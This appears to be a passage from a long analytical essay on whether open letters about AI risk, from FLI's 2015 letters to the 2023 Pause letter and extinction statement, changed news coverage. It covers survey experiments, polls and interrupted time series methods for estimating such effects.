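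Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much larger test with headlines about advanced AI risk. They tested whether stories about extinction make people less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whether such stories also reduce newspaper coverage of present harms is a separate question. The three experiments, conducted in 2024, included 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans, with some British participants in the second.

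Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or saw no headlines at all. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content and not in writing style. This table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's answers, compared with seeing no headlines:

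| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(An asterisk marks results that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. A dash means that they reported no such result.)

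The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so readers adopted part of the frame. The effect was less certain when the June participants used a ten-point scale, because it was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In May, the existential headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of immediate harms, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment, and the other ratings of immediate harm either rose or hardly changed. Overall, the results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals stop caring about present harms.

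The experiments provide less evidence about governments. A participant can give every risk the highest rating, but a parliament has limited time and a research agency has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

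People can also be concerned about AI without acting on that concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. If they are right, newspapers could make extinction a familiar subject without making it a political priority.

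### How people who work on AI frame it

Experiments show whether a few headlines change people's answers, but not how people combine the frames they come across over several years. To study this, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software that takes account of word order to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI into topics. They also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, about the topics, how they were related and how they were changing.

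The interviews revealed three main debates. One, about method, is whether engineers design AI systems from the top down or abilities emerge as the systems grow. Another, about mind, is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a person. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The interviewees used these ways of framing AI to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with new information, explaining their work to their families, and deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society.

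Readers may not simply adopt the press's frames. Someone could learn from the news that AI's abilities emerge unpredictably and still want development to go faster. Another reader could think of AI as a mere tool but want to slow its development because of job losses. Researchers who put all articles into a single "AI risk" frame would miss these combinations.

But the study can't show whether newspaper coverage reflects what the public thinks. Anthis and colleagues designed it to develop a theory rather than test one. They interviewed professionals, who know far more about AI than most readers. The interviewees were also responding to topics the researchers had drawn from newspapers and Twitter, so their answers unsurprisingly touched on the same subjects.

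### Coverage and opinion polls

Polls measure public opinion more directly than news coverage does, but they show a trend only if pollsters repeat the same question, in the same words, over several years. Fast and Horvitz acknowledged that the polls available to them had not been conducted over time. They nevertheless cited two one-time polls, from 2015 and 2016, as evidence of "increasing existential fear".

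Comparing different polls is no more reliable. A 2015 poll by the British Science Association was headlined as finding that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) cites a survey published in 2019 in which 34% of Americans thought that high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. These polls can't show whether public fear changed, because the questions and the countries were different. Comparing the 2015 figure with the 34% would suggest that fear had stayed about the same, while comparing it with the 12% would suggest that fear had fallen by almost two-thirds.

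Research on public attitudes has the same gap as research on news coverage. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025 and found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from them. Most covered AI in general or particular uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A change in support for AI in those surveys would therefore reveal little about fear of extinction.

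Single polls can still be compared with the coverage of their time, and in some respects the two agree. Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism about AI in the *New York Times*, and they report that the early polls found the same. In 2024 the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Similarly, among articles that described any harm from AI, Allaham and colleagues found societal harms such as job losses in about half and existential risk in only 7%.

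They agree much less on how prominent the idea of extinction was in 2015. If a third of people already saw AI as a threat to humanity, they can't have got the idea mainly from heavy news coverage, because there wasn't much. In 2016, for example, at most about one article in 300 in the *Wall Street Journal* was about advanced AI risk. Either a few widely read stories or decades of films might have been enough to give people the idea.

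None of these figures shows whether public fear rose when coverage surged in 2023, or after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. To find out, a researcher would need polls from before and after each event that asked the same question, in the same country and by the same method. Polls of 1,000 people each would be large enough to detect a rise from 34% to 40%, because the margin of error for the change would be about four percentage points.

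## What it takes to show that a letter or campaign changed coverage

To find out whether an open letter changed news coverage, a researcher has to estimate what coverage would have been like without the letter. Statisticians call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so the researcher has to infer it from evidence such as earlier coverage or coverage that the letter didn't affect.

Campaigners usually make the simpler argument that a letter changed coverage because the change came after the letter and journalists cited it. Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* reports a version of this argument. Although the pause never happened, signatories considered the Pause letter a success because more public discussion of AI's dangers followed.

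The conclusion can be false even if the first three statements are true. Journalists who cite a letter might have written about AI risk that week anyway, and mentioned the letter because it was new. Coverage may also have been rising already. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, so the number roughly doubled each month. The Pause letter came out in March. Anyone who compares that spring with the previous winter will find a large increase in AI news, whether or not the letter had any effect.

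*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that fewer press releases made overstated causal claims after Sumner and colleagues published their 2014 study of exaggeration in health news. It describes this as a correlation, since natural fluctuation or other changes between 2014 and 2015 could explain the drop.

### Comparing coverage with its earlier trend

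An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with a projection of the earlier trend. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They analysed 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies and found that the rate dropped by about 11% after the ban.

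The usual formula is:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since the event + error

For a letter about AI, the terms would mean the following:

- *Y* is the measure of coverage in a given week, such as the percentage of AI articles that are about advanced AI risk.
- *b0* is the level of coverage at the start of the study, when *time* is zero.
- *b1* is how much coverage rises or falls each week before the letter.
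- *after* is 0 before the letter and 1 afterwards, so *b2* is the sudden jump or drop when the letter appears.
- *time since the event* is 0 until the letter appears and then counts the weeks, so *b3* is the change in the weekly trend.
- *error* is the difference between the line and that week's actual figure.

The counterfactual is b0 + b1·time, which is the formula without the b2 and b3 terms. The letter's apparent effect after ten weeks is therefore b2 + 10·b3.

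Suppose 2.0% of AI articles are about advanced AI risk in the week a letter appears, and this share has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. Ten weeks later it is 4.0%. The earlier trend would have raised the share to 2.0 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.0% anyway, so the letter can have added at most 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 point. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 points to the letter.

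Suppose an AI company launched an impressive product the week before the letter, when the share was 1.9%. The earlier trend would have raised the share to 3.0% over the next eleven weeks, so the same calculation attributes the same 1.0 point to the launch. A researcher could add a second jump and a second change in trend to the formula. But estimating a trend takes at least two observations, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out, and there is only one week between the launch and the letter. Daily figures would give more observations, but they wouldn't help much if reporters took several weeks to try the product and write about it.

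The extra 1.0 point could also come from quite different patterns:

| Pattern | Jump (b2) | Change in weekly trend (b3) | Extra coverage after 10 weeks | Extra coverage after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faster growth | 0 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fading spike | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

A researcher who stopped after ten weeks and looked only at the total couldn't tell a lasting change from one that was about to disappear. *Attention and counter-framing in the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter* says that attention gained quickly can fade quickly, and describes Anthony Downs's theory of an "issue-attention cycle", which starts when a high-profile event attracts intense attention.

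The result also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. A straight line through the headline counts for December and February predicts about 3,700 headlines for March 2023, while continued growth at the same percentage rate gives about 5,200. If the count was growing at that percentage rate, a researcher who assumed a straight line could mistakenly credit the extra 1,500 headlines to a letter.

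Coverage in one week tends to resemble coverage in the weeks before and after, because reporters follow up on stories. This is called autocorrelation. Twenty similar weeks provide less information than twenty independent ones, so researchers who ignore autocorrelation usually report margins of error that are too small. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, reanalysed 190 published series with six methods, which handle autocorrelation in different ways or not at all. Pairs of methods disagreed about whether a result was statistically significant in 4% to 25% of cases, depending on the pair.

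Comparing a group only with its own earlier trend sometimes gets even the direction of an effect wrong. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers compared the winners with the losers and found that insurance increased visits to emergency departments. In *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, Baicker and Svoronos (2019) compared the winners only with their own earlier trend, and insurance seemed to have greatly reduced emergency visits.

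The method often works better than this. Baicker and Svoronos cite an earlier check of nine programmes in health facilities, where the method's results largely agreed with those of randomised trials in all but one case. They suggest it may be more reliable for local programmes, because outside events are easier to identify and allow for. That is much harder to do for an open letter that newspapers report around the world.

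### Finding coverage that the letter did not affect

A comparison group helps because events other than the letter or campaign should affect it too. Linden, in *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, gives the example of Florida, which in July 2000 stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. Motorcycle deaths had been falling since 1975, but they jumped straight after the change and kept rising. Deaths followed the same pattern in states that had not repealed their helmet laws, apparently because people across the country had started registering more motorcycles. Without those states for comparison, the new law would seem the obvious cause.

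A comparison group can also strengthen the case for an effect. Cigarette sales in California were already falling before the state raised tobacco taxes and funded anti-smoking campaigns, so the later decline might have happened anyway. But Linden found that sales then fell much faster in California than in Colorado, Idaho and Montana, where sales had previously followed a similar trend.

The best comparison group resembles the affected group in everything except the event. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* could compare England with Scotland, which has a similar population and health system, because the law applied only to England. A comparison group like this is hard to find for a letter about AI, because anyone with an internet connection can read the letter and news agencies can send the story to newspapers in many countries within hours.

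Researchers could use countries or languages in which the letter got little coverage as a comparison group. But newspapers there may also respond differently to other AI events. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, the number of AI articles grew about tenfold on the five Indian websites in their sample but only about threefold on BuzzFeed. If a letter had come out at the same time, someone using BuzzFeed as the comparison group could have wrongly attributed that difference to the letter.

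A comparison group that the letter partly affected causes the opposite error, making the letter's effect look too small. If a letter raises the share of articles about advanced AI risk by 1.0 percentage point in English-language newspapers and by 0.6 points in the comparison group, subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of 0.4 points, less than half the letter's actual effect on the English-language newspapers.

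Comparing outlets that reported the letter with outlets that ignored it is not much better. Editors who reported it were probably already more interested in AI risk, and editors who ignored it may still have read their competitors' stories.

Researchers could also use coverage of another technology, such as gene editing, as a comparison. This would help to detect general changes, such as cuts in newsroom staff, but not the effect of a new AI model. A new model would probably also affect coverage of other AI subjects, such as AI in medicine, so comparing with those could help to detect its effect. But if reporters wrote about the letter instead of medical AI, coverage of medical AI would fall, and the comparison would make the letter look more effective than it was.

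All these comparisons assume that the two groups would have kept the same relationship without the letter. In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) simulated thousands of data sets, some of which broke this kind of assumption, and concluded that violations are often impossible to detect. The most robust method they tested was to subtract the comparison series from the affected one at each point in time and look for a jump in the difference, allowing for a curved underlying trend.

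Choosing the publication date at random would solve most of these problems. Campaigners could pick two similar weeks in advance and toss a coin to decide in which one to publish, much as King and colleagues did with news articles. But one letter involves only one coin toss, so they would need to do this with many letters.

Researchers can sometimes use natural events that are effectively random to estimate effects. To study Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow collected 275,000 front-page headlines from eight newspapers, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He used rainfall to help estimate the effects of violent protests, because rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. For open letters, the closest equivalent may be unrelated news. A letter published on the day of a major earthquake will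 probably get less coverage than one published on a quiet day, however good its arguments are. With enough letters, a researcher could compare AI coverage in the months after letters published on quiet days with coverage in the months after those published on busy news days.

A study of whether letters change coverage would have to include letters that hardly anyone noticed. *Waves of Attention to Racial Injustice on Social Media*, which examined police killings in America, likewise included victims whose deaths received little public attention. Studying only famous letters would overestimate what a typical letter achieves, because those letters became famous by getting coverage.

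### Letters that follow the news

Campaigners choose when to publish, and may wait until people are already interested in a subject. Economists call a similar problem "Ashenfelter's dip". People often join job training programmes just after losing work, when their earnings are unusually low. Their earnings might have recovered without the training, so a before-and-after comparison makes the training look more effective than it is.

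When a letter is published during a surge of interest, extending the earlier trend in a straight line can understate or overstate the letter's effect. If the surge would have faded anyway, the prediction of coverage without the letter will be too high, and the letter will look less effective than it was. If the surge was still accelerating, the prediction will be too low, and the letter will look more effective than it was.

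The letter and the coverage can also have a common cause. A powerful new AI model might frighten researchers into writing a letter and give reporters a reason to write about AI risk in the same week. Coverage would then rise around the time of the letter even if no reporter had read it. Comparing this rise with coverage after similar releases that did not prompt a letter would help.

News coverage can prompt a letter, since people who write letters also read newspapers. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, observes that most studies of media and politics examine influence in only one direction, although scholars generally accept that it runs both ways. Researchers who assume that letters influence newspapers but never the reverse will attribute to the letters some of the interest that led people to write them.

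Some effects may take years to appear. A reporter who interviews a signatory about the letter might call her again a year later about something else. An editor might assign someone to cover AI full-time, and that reporter will keep finding stories long after people have forgotten the letter. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say interrupted time series work best for effects that appear quickly or after a known delay. They think a study of smoking bans should measure how many people smoke rather than how many get lung cancer, which can take a long and unpredictable time to develop. A study of a letter could similarly count how many newspapers have a full-time AI reporter, or how often reporters quote the signatories.

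Researchers also need to choose the date of the expected change before seeing the data. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* shows why. Its main analysis placed the change in 2017, and the anaemia rate in 2024 was 1.4 percentage points *below* the level projected from the earlier trend. When the researchers moved the change to 2016 or 2018, the rate was 0.4 or 1.4 points *above* the projected level, respectively. They reported all three results, but someone hoping to credit a letter could test its publication date, the date of the first front-page story about it and the day a celebrity signed it, then report only the most impressive result. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend also deciding in advance on the expected shape of the effect, such as a jump or a gradual rise.

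One way to check a result is to repeat the analysis for dates on which nothing relevant happened. If coverage often jumps as much in ordinary weeks as it did after a letter, the jump is poor evidence that the letter had an effect. Brogly and McElroy (2025) used a similar check in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* They measured 175 features of style, such as how often pronouns appeared, in 451 million headlines and links from news websites, and looked for lasting changes after the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They discarded 91 features that changed, because these had also changed after the announcement of earlier models that were unlikely to have affected headlines. One of those models, DeepMind's Gopher, wasn't available to the public.

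As another check, Baicker and Svoronos suggest having software find the sharpest break in the data without giving it the event's date. If the sharpest break in AI coverage came three months before the letter, something else probably mattered more.

Finally, a letter can change the measurement as well as the coverage. One item on a Cochrane review group's checklist, reprinted in *Effectiveness of brief interventions*, is whether the event could have affected how researchers collected their data. For example, if a letter popularised the phrase "existential risk", a search for that phrase would find a larger share of the relevant articles after the letter than before it, which would create a false trend.

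### Tracing a letter's influence

Researchers can also look for direct evidence of how a letter reached the news, most simply by counting the articles that name it. This count is a lower limit on the number of articles the letter influenced, because a reporter can get an idea from a letter without mentioning it. But the count usually overstates how many of the articles naming the letter were published because of it, since some would have appeared anyway. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), for example, mentions the Pause letter six months after its publication, but also reports on a forthcoming British summit on AI safety, which was news in its own right.

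Counting mentions doesn't show how important editors thought the letter was, either. CNN (2023) complained on the day of the extinction statement that news organisations were treating it as "just another headline".

Another method is to search for distinctive phrases from the letter. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that in September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of an open letter. Articles that quoted her would have spread the letter's wording even if they never mentioned the letter. If a phrase was new, counting its later uses gives a lower limit on how far the letter's ideas spread, because the search misses paraphrases, but if the phrase was already common, the count may be far too high, since people could have picked it up elsewhere.

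Researchers can also check whether reporters quote the signatories more often than before. The Axios article quotes Anthony Aguirre of FLI, who organised the Pause letter, about the British summit. This shows that an organiser can become a source for stories about other events. But many signatories are famous before they sign, so the total of their later quotations is an upper limit on the coverage that came from new contacts with reporters. Subtracting the quotations they would have been expected to get anyway gives a better estimate, though a signatory may also become better known for unrelated reasons.

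Researchers can ask reporters whether they would have written an article without the letter. Reporters may misremember, or may not know why an editor assigned them a story, so emails and planning notes from the time would be better evidence. The number of articles that reporters say they would not have written otherwise is a rough lower limit on the letter's effect, because it leaves out reporters who weren't interviewed.

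The rise in coverage above the predicted level is an upper limit on the letter's effect, provided that the prediction is right and nothing else reduced coverage. It is an upper limit because the rise also includes the effects of everything else that increased coverage at the same time.

Estimates from different kinds of evidence can be far apart even in a good study. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases about health research. They randomly chose some of the releases and suggested changes that would match their claims to the strength of the evidence. They then checked how many of the resulting news headlines did the same:

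| Comparison | Matching headlines with the change | Matching headlines without it |
|---|---|---|
| By random group | 56% | 52% |
| By what the press release actually said | 60% | 32% |

The four-point difference between the random groups is probably smaller than the true effect of careful wording, because press offices rejected some of the suggestions and many of the other releases were already careful. The 28-point difference may be larger than the true effect, because careful press releases may differ from careless ones in other ways that affect headlines. The true effect probably lies between the two.

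A similar range is possible for the invented letter about AI. Suppose that newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI each week, and that the share about advanced AI risk stays 1.0 percentage point above its expected path for ten weeks. That makes 100 extra articles. Sixty articles name the letter, and the reporters who wrote 25 of these say they would not otherwise have covered the subject. If they are right, and their articles did not replace others about advanced AI risk, the letter produced between 25 and 100 extra articles. The other 75 could be due to the letter, to the product launched the week before, or to both.

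## The open letters from 2015 to 2026 as test cases

Nobody seems to have published daily or weekly counts of news coverage around any of the open letters about AI, so judgements about what each letter achieved must rest on yearly or half-yearly figures, the order of events, and clues such as the names reporters quoted.

The letters' publication dates need checking. FLI's web page dates the 2015 letter by Russell and colleagues to 28 October 2015, although FLI announced it on 11 January. The same page dates the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, the month before it became public. A researcher who used these dates in an interrupted time series would look for a jump in coverage at the wrong time.

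### January 2015: the research letter

The 2015 letter gathered signatures quickly. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, listed just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers on 11 January. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) reported more than 4,000 signatures a week later, and the total has since reached 11,251. The signatories disagreed about the danger. They included Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both thought worrying about superintelligence was a poor use of time.

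Galef's announcement names 13 outlets that covered the letter, but this is FLI's own sample, and there seems to be no fuller count. The weapons campaign liked the letter because its attachment discussed autonomous weapons, but complained of "unfortunately few serious reviews" in the media. One sober report was CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, though even its subheading mentioned AI "developing beyond human control".

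Other events around the time of the letter could also have drawn coverage. Bostrom's book had been out for about six months, Musk had been warning about AI since the previous year, and Hawking's interview had appeared less than six weeks earlier. *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that manipulates people in order to escape, opened in British cinemas ten days after the announcement. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, whose villain is an AI that decides to wipe out humanity, followed in the spring.

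News about AI in general was also growing. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, many of which found that a large increase began between 2014 and 2016. In one of those studies, about 40% of the mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from the final year. Stories about AI risk would probably have become more common in those years even without the letters.

Musk's $10 million donation is harder to classify as a rival cause. He announced it on 15 January, four days after the letter, to fund the kind of research the letter recommended. If the conference and letter persuaded him to give the money, they partly caused the stories about the donation, even those that mention neither. But a billionaire giving that much to keep AI safe would be news even without an open letter, so any credit for those stories belongs to FLI's campaign as a whole.

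The letter prompted most of the articles written about it and gave reporters a list of respected researchers to call, but there is no evidence that it caused a lasting rise in coverage. Shen found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk stayed low until 2016, though a yearly figure could easily miss a short burst. The newspaper publishes nearly 40,000 articles a year, so twenty extra stories that January would have raised the share for 2015 by only 0.05 percentage points.

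### July 2015: the weapons letter

FLI's second letter of 2015 asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) summarises the letter's argument that such weapons would be feasible within years and might need no expensive or hard-to-get materials. They would therefore become cheap enough for every military power to mass-produce, and would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. If any major power started building them, an arms race would be almost inevitable. The signatories also feared a public backlash that would deprive people of AI's benefits.

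Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed the letter when it launched. The total later passed 20,000, according to a copy of the letter from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

The letter's own publicity used the phrase "killer robots", which people in AI safety complained about when it appeared in headlines that summer. Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015) reproduces the press release that reporters received under embargo. One of the release's headings is "Stakes are high as UN discusses future of 'killer robots'".

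In CSET's data, articles about killer robots peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015. Imbrie and colleagues write that this peak "coincided with significant outreach and media activity" by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning these weapons. Their only source for that activity is a page on the campaign's website, published that October, about a UN committee meeting. They claim only that the two coincided, and yearly data can't support a stronger claim, because UN talks in April, the open letter in July and another UN meeting in November all fell in the same year.

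The campaign's outreach is not a very convincing explanation, because it had been running since 2013, whereas the letter and its famous signatories were new. In its own account, the campaign "welcomes" the letter, which was available on FLI's website, and reports that much of the media attention went to Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky. That fits CSET's finding that articles in this category mentioned Musk more than anyone else. *Terminator Genisys* may also have helped, since it opened in American cinemas about four weeks before the letter. Of CSET's 480 killer-robot articles from 2012 to 2020, 71 contained the word "terminator".

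Imbrie and colleagues suggest a similar cause for a smaller rise in 2017: *Slaughterbots*, a short film about lethal drones that went viral after its first showing at a UN event. But the film came out in November, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the year, and another open letter about weapons had appeared in August.

Weekly counts of killer-robot stories would help show whether the letter or the UN talks drove coverage. If the counts rose as much during the talks in April and November as in late July, the talks and the campaigners who attended them probably mattered most. A single peak in the last week of July would suggest that the letter did.

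The weapons letter very likely caused a burst of stories, because many newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, covered it in the same week, which is hard to explain otherwise. But these stories were about weapons, and the letter may even have made coverage of advanced AI risk less clear by linking people known for worrying about superintelligence to a different problem.

### March 2023: the Pause letter

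FLI's next big letter asked AI companies not to train any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the number of signatories as more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders. The letter is dated 22 March, but newspapers began reporting it about a week later. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats it as one of many news events that fed fear of AI after ChatGPT appeared. The events came close together:

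| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early February 2023 | Microsoft relaunches its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology |
| 12 March | The *New York Times* publishes a column by Ezra Klein about the dangers of AI |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 21 March | Google releases its chatbot, Bard |
| 24 March | The *New York Times* publishes an essay on AI by the historian Yuval Noah Harari |
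| About 29 March | Newspapers report the Pause letter, and *TIME* publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay |
| 1 May | The *New York Times* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |

Monthly counts can't separate these causes because GPT-4, Bard and the news of the letter all arrived within about two weeks. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* attributes the growth in headlines that winter and spring partly to the steady supply of new products. The letter also names GPT-4 in its main request, so articles about the letter will mention the model, and a search for either will find stories about both.

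GPT-4 may have helped cause the letter as well as the coverage. But *Why They're Worried* (2023), which examines why experts signed, says that FLI had collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. FLI must have been working on the letter at about the time GPT-4 came out, if not earlier, so the launch may have influenced the letter's wording more than FLI's decision to write it.

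The letter can get credit for coverage it didn't cause. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) write that "since then" much media attention has focused on long-term risks and fears of extinction, and they give Klein and Harari as examples. Their footnotes date Klein's column to 12 March, ten days before the date on the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. They date Harari's essay to 24 March, before most people had heard of the letter, so the letter probably didn't prompt that either.

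Yudkowsky's essay was a reply to the letter, and its headline said that pausing AI development wasn't enough. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors also wrote a reply, asking people to focus on present harms instead. Neither piece would have existed in the same form without the letter. One advantage of a specific demand, as these replies show, is that people can argue about whether to meet it. *Why They're Worried* calls the public reaction "explosive" but does not count articles. It adds that only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, became known to the public.

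The most useful data come from Ryazanov and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's launch, warnings tripled as a share of the language they labelled, and statements by named speakers and references to leaders also increased. Open letters supply both warnings and quotable people, but product launches also supply quotable people, and one of the study's examples of a leader is Sam Altman of OpenAI, "riding the wave of ChatGPT". The study compares only the six months before the launch with the six months after, and two-thirds of the second period had passed before anyone reported the March 2023 open letter. Because each article has a publication date, a weekly chart could show whether warnings jumped at the end of March or had been rising since December. Xian and colleagues, who also have dated articles, report that spikes in coverage coincided with both major AI developments and policy discussions,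 which gives little help in separating the effects of the two.

Sweden should be a good place to look for an effect, because Tegmark, who initiated the letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers' opinion pages from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these articles among themselves and decided whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks included extinction and other hypothetical dangers.

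Articles about short-term risks grew most after January 2023, while those about long-term risks grew only modestly. So if the Pause letter changed Swedish opinion pages, its main effect was not to add essays about extinction. But the study covers only 74 articles from more than 23 years. The coders also seem to have read different articles, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. And editors choose opinion pieces from what people send them, so the pages may have reflected who was writing. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians only 14.

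The Pause letter is more likely than either of the 2015 letters to have started a debate about advanced AI itself. Coverage had been doubling every month before the letter appeared, and nobody knows how much the letter added.

### May 2023: the extinction statement

On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, whose research had helped to make chatbots possible, had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of the article, which discusses threats to jobs and says that, according to the biggest worriers, AI could be a risk to humanity "somewhere down the line". Hinton had not signed the Pause letter, but four weeks later he was a leading signatory of the extinction statement. His resignation is therefore both a rival explanation for that spring's coverage and part of the reason the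 statement was newsworthy.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. CJR explains that the statement was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that the organisers hadn't wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

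The publicity for the statement made a stronger claim than the statement itself. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk. Roose similarly wrote of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

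The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* lists the *New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the many outlets that covered the statement. It also describes a change of attitude in Washington. A few months earlier the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, but now a national research plan called for work on existential risk. The White House had released that plan a week before the statement came out, so the plan is not evidence that the statement influenced policy.

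Coverage is easier to attribute to the statement than to the Pause letter, because no AI launch on the scale of GPT-4 happened in the same week. Most of the stories about extinction on 30 and 31 May probably appeared because of the statement. Whether coverage stayed higher in June and July is unknown, because Ryazanov and colleagues' data stop the day after the statement and nobody seems to have extended them.

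*Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that people call both the FLI letter and the Center for AI Safety letter "the Pause letters", although only FLI's asked for a pause. A researcher who counted mentions of "the pause letter" could therefore attribute some coverage of the Center for AI Safety's letter to FLI's.

### Whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms

According to *Measuring the Machine*, virtually all critics of the two 2023 letters thought the letters did not adequately address current problems. Fortune (2023) wrote on the day of the extinction statement that the one-sentence statement repeated the Pause letter's main fault by directing attention towards possible long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias. If the critics were right, the letters changed what journalists covered as well as how much they wrote.

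Late in 2023, someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction checked this complaint against five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New policies | President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes | Three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI summit that November concerned existential risk |
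| Google searches | Interest in existential risk mostly had no detectable effect on interest in present harms or in people and groups working on them | The result depends on a very simple causal model |
| Twitter followers | People who campaign about present harms gained followers at least as quickly as before | Some may have gained them by criticising talk of extinction |
| Grants | Two large foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms | Foundations may decide on grants months in advance |
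| Environmentalism | It was unclear whether climate change had distracted people from air pollution | Air pollution could have fallen even if climate change was a distraction |

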